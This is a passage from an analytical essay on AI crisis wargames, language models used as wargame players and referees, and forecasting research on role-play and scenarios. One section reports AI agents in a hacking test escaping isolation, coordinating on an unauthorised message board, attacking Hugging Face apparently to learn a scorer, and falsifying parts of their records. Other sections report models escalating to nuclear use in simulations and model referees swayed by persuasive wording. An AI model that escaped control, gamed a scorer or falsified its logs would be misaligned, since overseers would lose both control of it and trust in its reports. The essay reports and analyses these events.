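| European exercises | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then a downloadable rival appears with few safeguards | Agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis |

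Participants mostly asked for protection against the disaster they had just been shown. The 119 people in Viral Uplift ranked biological surveillance first after spending two hours on a pandemic scenario. A government with a limited budget can't use these rankings to choose between biological surveillance and backup power systems, because no group had to compare the two.

A request is more persuasive when it recurs across different crises. In Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises, participants wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems quickly and with their own expertise. The lack of this ability was most awkward for the European officials, because their government had funded the company whose model the criminals were using and had to rely on that company's account of the risks. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had made a mistake.

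Participants in Two Moonshots heard the same briefings but disagreed about policy. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Inviting different people could probably change a committee's recommendation, so the reasons participants gave are more informative than the number who favoured each policy.

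### When AI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, agents that were supposed to be isolated got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

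The Robot Insurgency participants were right to worry about attribution, but in the real attack the answer came in stages. The attack began on 11 July. By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the model or its owner. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected them to the attack the next day, nine days after it began, and announced this on 21 July. An independent account of the motive did not appear until METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

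In RAND's scenario, participants learned from a single briefing after a week that AI agents were responsible. They still wanted ways to find out who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident, and both questions mattered in July. They also wanted to understand a rogue AI's psychology. METR could study this because OpenAI shared more than a thousand records of the July agents' actions and private reasoning. But agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records METR evaluated, and METR had to rely on AI tools that were often unreliable to read much of the material. A government investigating a hostile country's AI might get no records at all.

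Some participants in every run had argued that defenders would need AI of their own. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and the analysis took hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so Hugging Face had to use a downloadable model on its own computers. None of the requests that Smith and colleagues list mentions this problem, and it would be easy to add to a future scenario.

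OpenAI also failed to use an early warning. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant this was. A faster government laboratory wouldn't have fixed that. The European officials' request for regular information from developers would come closer to fixing it, but a company can't pass on a warning that its own leaders haven't recognised.

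Private organisations handled most of the response. Hugging Face repaired its own systems, brought in outside specialists to help investigate, and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI stopped the tests, which it could do because it was running the agents. The RAND committee could not do the same because the agents it faced had spread across the world.

The attack also killed nobody and didn't take over any factories, and the United States didn't come close to a confrontation with China. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and it makes it much easier to accept one of RAND's premises, that AI agents could attack outsiders without anyone telling them to. It doesn't show that such agents could spread through the world's infrastructure and stay there. The timing wasn't a successful forecast either. RAND set its story in late 2025 or early 2026 because AI was improving so quickly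 that the designers wanted to explore what a near-term crisis could look like.

### Rehearsals inside AI companies

AI companies now hold crisis exercises of their own. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen politically after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

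Later that day, Wilkins (2026) retold the story for Futurism in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, which referred to "Pentagon-style war games". Curi had mentioned the Pentagon only to point out that such planning is common. OpenAI had told her that teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios", which it doesn't treat as inevitable, but its statement didn't mention a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

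Neither company has published its scenarios or results, so outsiders can't tell which parts were premises and which the executives decided. Curi reports one assumption, that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and, after a disaster, would move quickly to shut down AI but struggle to do it. This is a convenient belief for an AI company, and a useful exercise would include someone with a reason to challenge it, such as a former congressional aide playing the Democratic leadership.

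The companies also seem to be preparing for a different problem. RAND's participants tried to work out how to stop an attack, while the planning Curi describes is mainly about educating members of Congress so that companies can influence the laws passed after an attack. That may lead to better laws, but it won't help anyone find and switch off a rogue agent.

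## Language models as players and referees

A language model such as ChatGPT can play every role in a scenario as often as a designer likes, whereas RAND needed 50 people to play its Robot Insurgency scenario four times, and *Intelligence Rising*'s facilitators took nearly four years to run 43 games. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, explains that human games cost so much that a designer usually gets only one or two runs with one group, but models can play a scenario thousands of times, with different starting conditions and dice rolls, before any people play it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,615 games about a dispute over Greenland, each with models in six roles for five rounds, for a total of 108,450 recorded actions.

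Models can also stand in for people who would never take part, such as members of the Russian security council. They can respond to moves that players describe in ordinary language, whereas most earlier computer wargames limited players to a fixed list of actions. War Room (2026) reports that teachers at the US Army War College already use a model to help write student teams' intelligence summaries, which list the enemy units each team has found.

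### The same crisis, played by experts and by models

In the closest comparison with human players, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president while many Chinese militia boats confronted an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The team first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the team had to choose a response. The teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

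The researchers gave the same briefings to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ran 80 games for each set-up. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary players and then their decision. For 16 of the 21 actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could easily have missed some real differences.

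The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. When the researchers added to the briefing that the president's priorities were protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often, not less.

The imaginary players hardly argued. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when they told the models that players had to debate their way to agreement. When they described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, they found no significant difference in what the teams did. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, by contrast, the advice people gave depended on what they feared most. If the players' descriptions don't affect a model's output, changing the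 cast across a thousand games adds no variety.

Longer discussions made the models more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the humans. Few people reading the results of such a game would think to ask how many words of dialogue the designer had requested.

### Why newer models reach for nuclear weapons

Those three models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better discussions from their successors. Escalation remains an open question with newer models, though. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through simulated crises. According to a summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the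 battlefield, were used in 95% of the simulations.

That figure comes from *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They expected to see the same thing, but at first they didn't. In their game, language models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. The models set off some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical weapons. When Red was then given an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

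So one line in the premises may matter more than anything in the model's character. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, though. They also point out that their game let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. Both explanations could be right, since a goal of winning may prompt a model to draw on that material.

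Models aren't always more aggressive than human players. In a 2024 game about the Taiwan Strait, the humans played more aggressively than the AI, according to the National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report* (2024). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. With results this sensitive, headlines about aggressive AI may largely reflect how a prompt was worded.

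### ChatGPT plays Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT in the role of Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The prompt specified how much weight to give each Russian institution and included a penalty for escalation. A gamemaster checked ChatGPT's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

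ChatGPT, playing Russia, was good at creating problems. When Norway tried to board the platform, it blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés then disagreed over whether to press on or hold back to avoid losing the argument in public. Their disagreement is useful because they are real officials, and their governments can examine it without trusting the model's portrayal of Russia.

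Four outside experts on Russia also reviewed the game, and their feedback was that this Russia was too logical. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, never had its leader call another head of state, and carried out every plan without corruption or supply problems. It kept up much the same pressure whatever NATO did, and its aims were unclear. It also got facts wrong. It offered Poland favourable terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it declared a safety zone under a treaty that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for one.

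Wolfe attributes some of the caution to the escalation penalty. Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, while Wolfe's never mentioned them. At least part of that difference comes from what the designers asked for. The institute had no human team playing Russia for comparison, so the reviewers could judge only whether the moves looked plausible.

### Snow Globe: a model at each player's elbow

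The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies, used models mainly as assistants. In-Q-Tel's Snow Globe system can play characters, invent new events and judge results in open-ended games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked on a geopolitical crisis between countries with made-up names. Each player picked a GPT-4o assistant with a set temperament, such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Tactician.

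Players used the assistants to orient themselves, compare options and draft recommendations. Those who answered a survey by the system's builders rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. These figures would fit four replies from the six players. All the respondents agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", which shows that they found its answers convincing but not that the answers were true.

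Brennan and colleagues report that some answers broke off partway and others were so long that they discouraged players. In an earlier trial with a much smaller model, assistants that the team had tailored to each player behaved almost alike, and in testing that model often turned to negotiation whatever its assigned character. The April assistants, however, had recognisable temperaments. This doesn't contradict the 2024 findings on pacifists and sociopaths, because it is easier to give one adviser a slant than to work out how six people with different slants would decide.

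They also defend language models' tendency to make things up, which is a serious fault in most uses. A referee in an open-ended game has to invent results that nobody planned, and they call this "hallucination with purpose".

### When one model writes both the move and the result

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, see a danger in this ability. They argue that when models run a game, the model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulation. For example, a model playing China might write that its spies quietly copy an American company's AI, and the same model, as referee, might then write that the company notices nothing. In a game with human players, the person playing the company would ask how the spies got past the guards.

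If one model drafts the scenario, plays all the sides and rules on the results, the exercise has a single author, as a novel does, and Yudkowsky's objection to learning from fiction applies almost in full.

Matlin and Riedl name five ways these games fail. Decision laundering, the most political, makes a preference or a guess look like a tested finding, so an official can cite "the simulation" instead of defending a choice. Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why a move succeeded. In role collapse, characters stop having separate interests and all sound like the same model, much as the 2024 teams did. Escalation-through-adjudication happens when the referee's rulings escalate a crisis, for instance when a player orders a warning shot and the referee decides that it sinks a ship. Failure of strategic imagination means that models fall back on familiar moves. League and Dawson saw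 something like this in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

Human facilitators make opaque and escalatory rulings too, as *Intelligence Rising* showed. But a clever player can mislead a model referee by wording an action persuasively. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees of a tabletop horror game. The models ruled wrongly 3.6% of the time when the player described an action neutrally, 9.6% when the player appealed to authority, and 17% when the player offered reasoning that only sounded logical. For GPT-5.4, such reasoning raised the error rate by almost 35 percentage points. *Call of Cthulhu* has written rules to check a ruling against, but a game about superintelligence has hardly any, so a model referee might reward whichever player sounds most like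 an expert.

Model referees may also overestimate how well plans will work. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), researchers had an AI agent make plans inside a language model's simulation of a strategy game, then replayed its orders in the real game. When the model lacked information about what the other players would do, the plans did better in the simulation than in the real game. The plan with the best predicted result is often the one the model is most wrong about, and giving the agent more plans to choose from increased the predicted gain but not the real one.

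### What is left for them to do

Matlin and Riedl would keep such games out of planning, policy and crisis response unless someone first makes a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit. They still consider the games suitable now for stress-testing AI agents that might influence real decisions. If a model that a government wants to use as an adviser recommends a nuclear strike in a game, the government learns something about the model, even if the game is unrealistic.

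Wolfe recommends stress-testing people instead. The invented safety zone was a factual error, but it forced the attachés to work out how to answer a false legal claim that sounded reasonable, which a real opponent might make on purpose. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) similarly argues for using simulations to explore policies rather than to predict their results. Someone exploring policies can ask what made runs diverge, even though the disagreement would look like a defect to someone who wants a prediction. According to Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), models can draft rulings, but a person should make the final call and separate real insights from quirks of the game.

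Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever match professionals in open-ended games. Cohen thinks human players make a game resemble a real crisis because they forget things, hold grudges against the facilitator and care about surviving. That is a good reason not to treat a model's choices as a stand-in for a president's. The lack of these traits matters much less when a model lists fifty ways a plan to shut down data centres could fail, because even if forty are silly, engineers can check the other ten.

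### A thousand runs of one story

Repetition is still less valuable than it looks. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a very precise wrong answer. If real leaders would escalate a certain crisis 30% of the time and a model does so 60% of the time, the model's measured rate will typically be within about 15 percentage points of 60% after ten games and within about 1.5 after a thousand. Even after a thousand games, it will be about 30 points higher than the rate for real leaders.

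Using several models helps if their errors differ. If each pair of models has errors with correlation r, then k models are worth roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. The Greenland games used eight models. With r = 0, they would count as eight sources. With r = 0.7, which is an invented figure but not an absurd one for systems trained on much of the same text, they would count as about 1.4.

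A commentary in Defense One (2025) argues that AI is fairly safe to use in wargames where people can cross-check the results, and most dangerous in a completely new game about a poorly understood problem. Games about AI futures are close to that worst case, because nobody can check a simulated takeoff against a real one. Models have probably also been trained on *AI 2027*, accounts of games like those described here, and decades of novels about machines that turn on their makers. If 900 of 1,000 runs end with a reckless race and a treacherous AI, that might be because the premises make this outcome likely, or because the model is reproducing the usual plot of such stories.

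No published study seems to have tested which it is. For historical games, League and Dawson propose starting from the exact historical record, changing it a little more each time, and seeing when the model stops reciting what happened. A designer could do the same with the plot of *AI 2027*, first making three companies equal instead of having one dominate, then removing the theft, then stating that the AI is aligned. If the AI still betrayed everyone, the designer would know that the runs were repeating a story. As a second check, the designer could have models predict what human players chose in games with unpublished records.

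A language model may be better suited than a person to play the AI in these games. Steven Adler had to imagine being an AI when he played one, which a model doesn't have to do. League and Dawson argue that how machines make decisions is a proper subject for wargames, and it becomes more relevant as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI. But today's models are not superintelligent, and one that plays a scheming AI convincingly may be drawing on fiction about scheming AIs.

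## Experiments on whether role-play and scenarios improve forecasts

Researchers can test role-play on disputes that have already ended, but they can't compare a game about superintelligence with the real thing. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong, of the Wharton School, took real conflicts, disguised most of them, and asked people to predict what the parties had decided. Groups that acted out a conflict reached the real decision about twice as often as people who only read about it and made a prediction. But in other experiments, people who imagined or elaborated a future on their own mainly came to see it as more likely.

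### Acting out real conflicts

Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once played the managers of rival generators to see how a new wholesale market would behave. They ignored the result because it was so far from what they believed. A manager later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tells this story and then describes a proper test of role-play.

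Green compared three methods, using the same written description of each conflict and the same list of possible decisions. Some people read the description and picked the likeliest decision, which he called unaided judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. Students acted out the conflict in groups, and each group's decision counted as its forecast, a method Green later called "simulated interaction".

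In a role-play of a nurses' pay dispute, for example, each group of students had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The students read their roles before the description of the dispute, put on name badges and arranged their own meetings. If they hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Of the 22 groups, 18 reached the same agreement as the real negotiators.

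*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three new conflicts to five earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners dispute revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
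| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker's managers consider new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee challenges her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

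The averages cover 354 unaided forecasts, 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists, and 105 role-plays. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries (½⁸). Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better than the others. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students, managers and others typically expected game theorists to be right 50% of the time and novice role-players 40%.

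Taking the most common decision across several role-play groups improved accuracy further. That decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. The exception was the artists' protest, in which only 4 of 14 groups reached the real decision. More groups would probably not have corrected that forecast, though the most common choice was close to what happened.

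### The dispute over the Euphrates

In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind its dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow into Iraq. Iraq depended on the river for nearly all its water. Both countries were military dictatorships, their troops were massing on the border, and Iraq had threatened to bomb the dam. Saudi Arabia then called the two sides together.

Green asked forecasters whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would voluntarily release more water. Syria released more water. About half of the 35 students who used unaided judgement predicted this, compared with six of the eight game theorists and nine of the ten role-play groups.

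The football dispute is good evidence that the students did not get this dispute right simply because they like to agree. They might have such a bias, since nobody in a classroom gains anything from a war and a deal lets everyone go home. But the real football players went on strike for most of the regular season, and six of the ten groups ended up with a strike that long. Most of the game theorists also expected a strike, though they were evenly divided over whether it would be short, medium or long.

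### Thinking about the other side

The usual advice to anyone in a conflict is to stand in the other person's shoes. Green and Armstrong tested this in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. Across nine conflicts, the experts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

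So knowing the roles isn't enough. A person thinking alone has to guess what the union will demand, how the managers will answer, and how the union will react to that answer. An error in the first guess carries over into the others. In a role-play, each student represents only one side and gets replies from people with different goals.

The author of a scenario who asks "what would China do now?" is in much the same position as the naval students.

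Comparing a conflict with similar past ones also helps, though less than role-play. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who used analogies in a structured way were right 45% of the time. This method is hard to use for forecasting an AI takeoff, which has no close precedent.

### Reasons for caution

Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample. Role-play's accuracy ranged from 29% to 90% across them, so its accuracy in another dispute could be far from 62%. The real outcomes also didn't always match a single option, so Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, compared with 4.3 for the game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for random choices.

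The lists of options are a bigger problem. In six of the eight conflicts, the list was written after the dispute was over. Forecasting is much easier with a list of three or four possibilities that includes the right one, and a government in a new crisis has no such list. The lists don't explain why role-play did better than the other methods, because every forecaster saw the same list.

Green's 2005 comparison left out one conflict from his first study, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products and nobody played the consumers. Game theorists were right 84% of the time, and role-players 76%. Green dropped the case after Armstrong (2002) commented on the study in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, because it involved no interaction between opposing parties. The reason is sensible, but the omission removed the only conflict in which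 game theorists had been more accurate. With the case included, the averages are 63% for role-play and 37% for game theorists, so the main result still holds.

Armstrong thought the study's design had favoured the game theorists and that role-play's real advantage was probably larger. He was not a neutral judge, since many of the role-play results came from his own earlier work. Game theory may also be able to produce better forecasts than the game theorists gave. For the first study, Green wrote to 558 addresses and got forecasts from 21 people, and he found no evidence that any of them had built a formal model.

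In 2005 Green could find no research comparing reasonable methods in this way other than his own and Armstrong's. The gap they found is large enough that some of it would probably appear in someone else's test. But the finding relies heavily on the work of two collaborators, so an independent team should test it on disputes that are still unresolved, as Green suggested.

### Imagining one outcome

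*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates shortly before the 1976 US presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

The students had learned nothing new about either candidate. Carroll explains the result by the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Students who had just pictured Carter's victory could picture it again more easily, and they took this ease as a sign that it would happen.

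Earlier researchers had thought the effect came from explaining an event, because an explanation supplies causes. Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. If this holds more widely, a scenario can persuade its writer before the writer has worked out why it would happen.

In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record didn't differ. Perhaps a record is easier to estimate from past seasons, so imagining a season affects the prediction less.

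### A chain that seems likelier than its last link

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

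Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes the suspension. Forecasters made the same mistake with a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which they put at 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when a dramatic rise in oil prices came with it. Shell's planners wrote causes like that price rise into their scenarios.

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives an invasion a 2% chance, and a suspension a 30% chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%. But the forecaster thinks of the 30% first and doesn't lower it enough. Someone who sees only the suspension has no cause in mind and starts from a much lower number.

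Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did, although this excludes murders for any other reason. Adding a good motive for a betrayal to an AI scenario likewise makes the betrayal seem more likely.

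The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. No forecaster gave both estimates, so none contradicted themselves. The people who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate could be the worse one. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to set a probability.

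The wording of the question may matter too. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that errors like this one can disappear when the question is about frequencies. After an AI game, a facilitator could ask players in how many of 100 possible futures an AI takes over, and then in how many of those it does so after a theft. Players would find it hard to give a larger number for the second question, which covers only futures they counted in the first.

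### How the branches add up to more than 100%

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, collected experts' predictions for nearly twenty years. The main result, as Collins summarises it in *Expert Political judgment*, was that the experts hardly did better than someone giving each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. The best were "foxes", who combined many small ideas and changed their minds fairly readily. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, did worse.

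Tetlock also had experts work through detailed scenarios of how a country's future could unfold. He reported in the same book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), that the probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive outcomes summed to more than 1. The foxes were more prone to this than the hedgehogs. They were more willing to take each scenario seriously, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the other scenarios enough to compensate.

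In an invented example, a forecaster considers three outcomes for a given date. The forecaster gives 20% to an AI company having built a superintelligence and lost control of it, 30% to a company having built one and kept control, and 50% to nobody having built one. The forecaster then divides the loss of control by its main cause, giving 9% to thieves releasing a stolen copy, 8% to a government giving the AI too much authority, 10% to an AI sabotaging the training of its successor, and 8% to everything else. Each figure looks modest, but together they raise the estimate for loss of control from 20% to 35%.

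| Outcome | First estimate | Only loss of control unpacked | All three unpacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built, control lost | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Built, control kept | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Not built | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Total | 100% | 115% | 150% |
| Loss of control, rescaled to a total of 100% | 20% | 30% | 23% |

Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 100% again, but it doesn't remove the distortion if the forecaster unpacked only one outcome. In the middle column, the probability of loss of control still rises from 20% to 30% without any new evidence. A workshop that spends a day on ways to lose control of an AI and ten minutes on ways to keep it is likely to have this effect. Unpacking every outcome in the same way brings the figure most of the way back to 20%.

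If the probabilities add up to more than 100%, at least one of them is wrong, but the total doesn't indicate which. The forecaster may have forgotten about theft at the start, which would make the 20% too low. Deciding between the two figures would require evidence about theft, such as how well companies guard their models.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The best test of whether scenario methods help with real forecasts came from a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, in which volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by the end of 2011.

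In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Both courses took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate more possible futures and to use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events happen, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gap between forecast and result for each possible outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. People with scenario training did better than those with no training, and people with probability training did better still.

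The evidence for the second difference is weaker than for the first. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied participants from the same year but left out those who had answered too few questions. Scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, with no significant difference between them. The organisers merged the two courses the next year, so results from later years can't show whether one worked better than the other.

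These results don't conflict with Tetlock's, and he was one of the researchers. The scenario course was very different from writing one long, vivid story. Trainees had to consider best and worst cases and question their assumptions. The course also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that sum to more than 1. The experiment can't show which part of the course worked, and the warnings may have helped as much as the scenarios.

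In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which principles they had used for a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar cases were the most accurate, while those that relied on "other perspectives" were among the least accurate. This evidence is weak, because people may have turned to other perspectives mainly on harder questions, but it fits Green and Armstrong's finding about thinking oneself into a role.

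### Recent tests with AI and climate futures

The *Intelligence Rising* player surveys remain unpublished, but Kestin and Soares (2026) report before-and-after figures for a talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions.

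The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from wide bands, which exaggerates the change. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

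Kestin and Soares take the higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. People may have done so, and for good reasons, since an argument can contain information. But Carroll's students changed their estimates without hearing any argument. The Harvard survey also had no comparison group, and Soares was testing the effect of his own talk. The survey shows that an hour can change people's estimates, but not whether the new estimates are better.

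Describing a future vividly doesn't always make it seem more likely. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people read personalised messages about two climate futures, one in which society acts and one in which it doesn't. Afterwards they thought the good future was less likely than a control group did, and their estimate for the bad one hardly changed. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. A detailed account of success may have reminded readers how much would have to go right.

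A scenario can also change how people feel about a risk without changing their estimate of it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used an AI to write themselves into an episode from a possible future. Two long-term risks felt closer to them afterwards, but their attitudes changed less reliably. A player who is shaken by an AI game may not have changed any forecast, so organisers who want to know should ask for numerical estimates.

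### Where the extra information comes from

Role-play helped Green's groups because each player had to respond to other people. The student playing Syria didn't control what Iraq demanded, and the ten groups provided ten separate samples of how people with those aims and constraints behave. Carroll's students and Tetlock's experts could draw only on what they already knew, and imagining a future made it seem more likely to them.

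Interaction is probably useful even when people's interests aren't opposed. In the forecasting tournament, people in teams all wanted the same thing, but they did better than people working alone because they shared news and criticised each other's reasons. In the first year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.31 in the last week of a question, compared with 0.22 for untrained team members. Both groups with opposed interests and groups with a shared goal exposed each person to input from others.

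This gives a rough way to rank the AI exercises. A tabletop game in which different people play Washington, Beijing and a company is closest to Green's method. RAND's committees are further away, because everyone is on the same side and the opponent appears only in the briefing. They are more like the drug company's board, a case in which role-players were right 76% of the time and people using unaided judgement 34%. Acting out a committee may therefore still show how it will decide, but it can't show how China will respond. A story by one author, or a game in which one language model plays everybody, gets little or no input from anyone else.

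### From pay disputes to superintelligence

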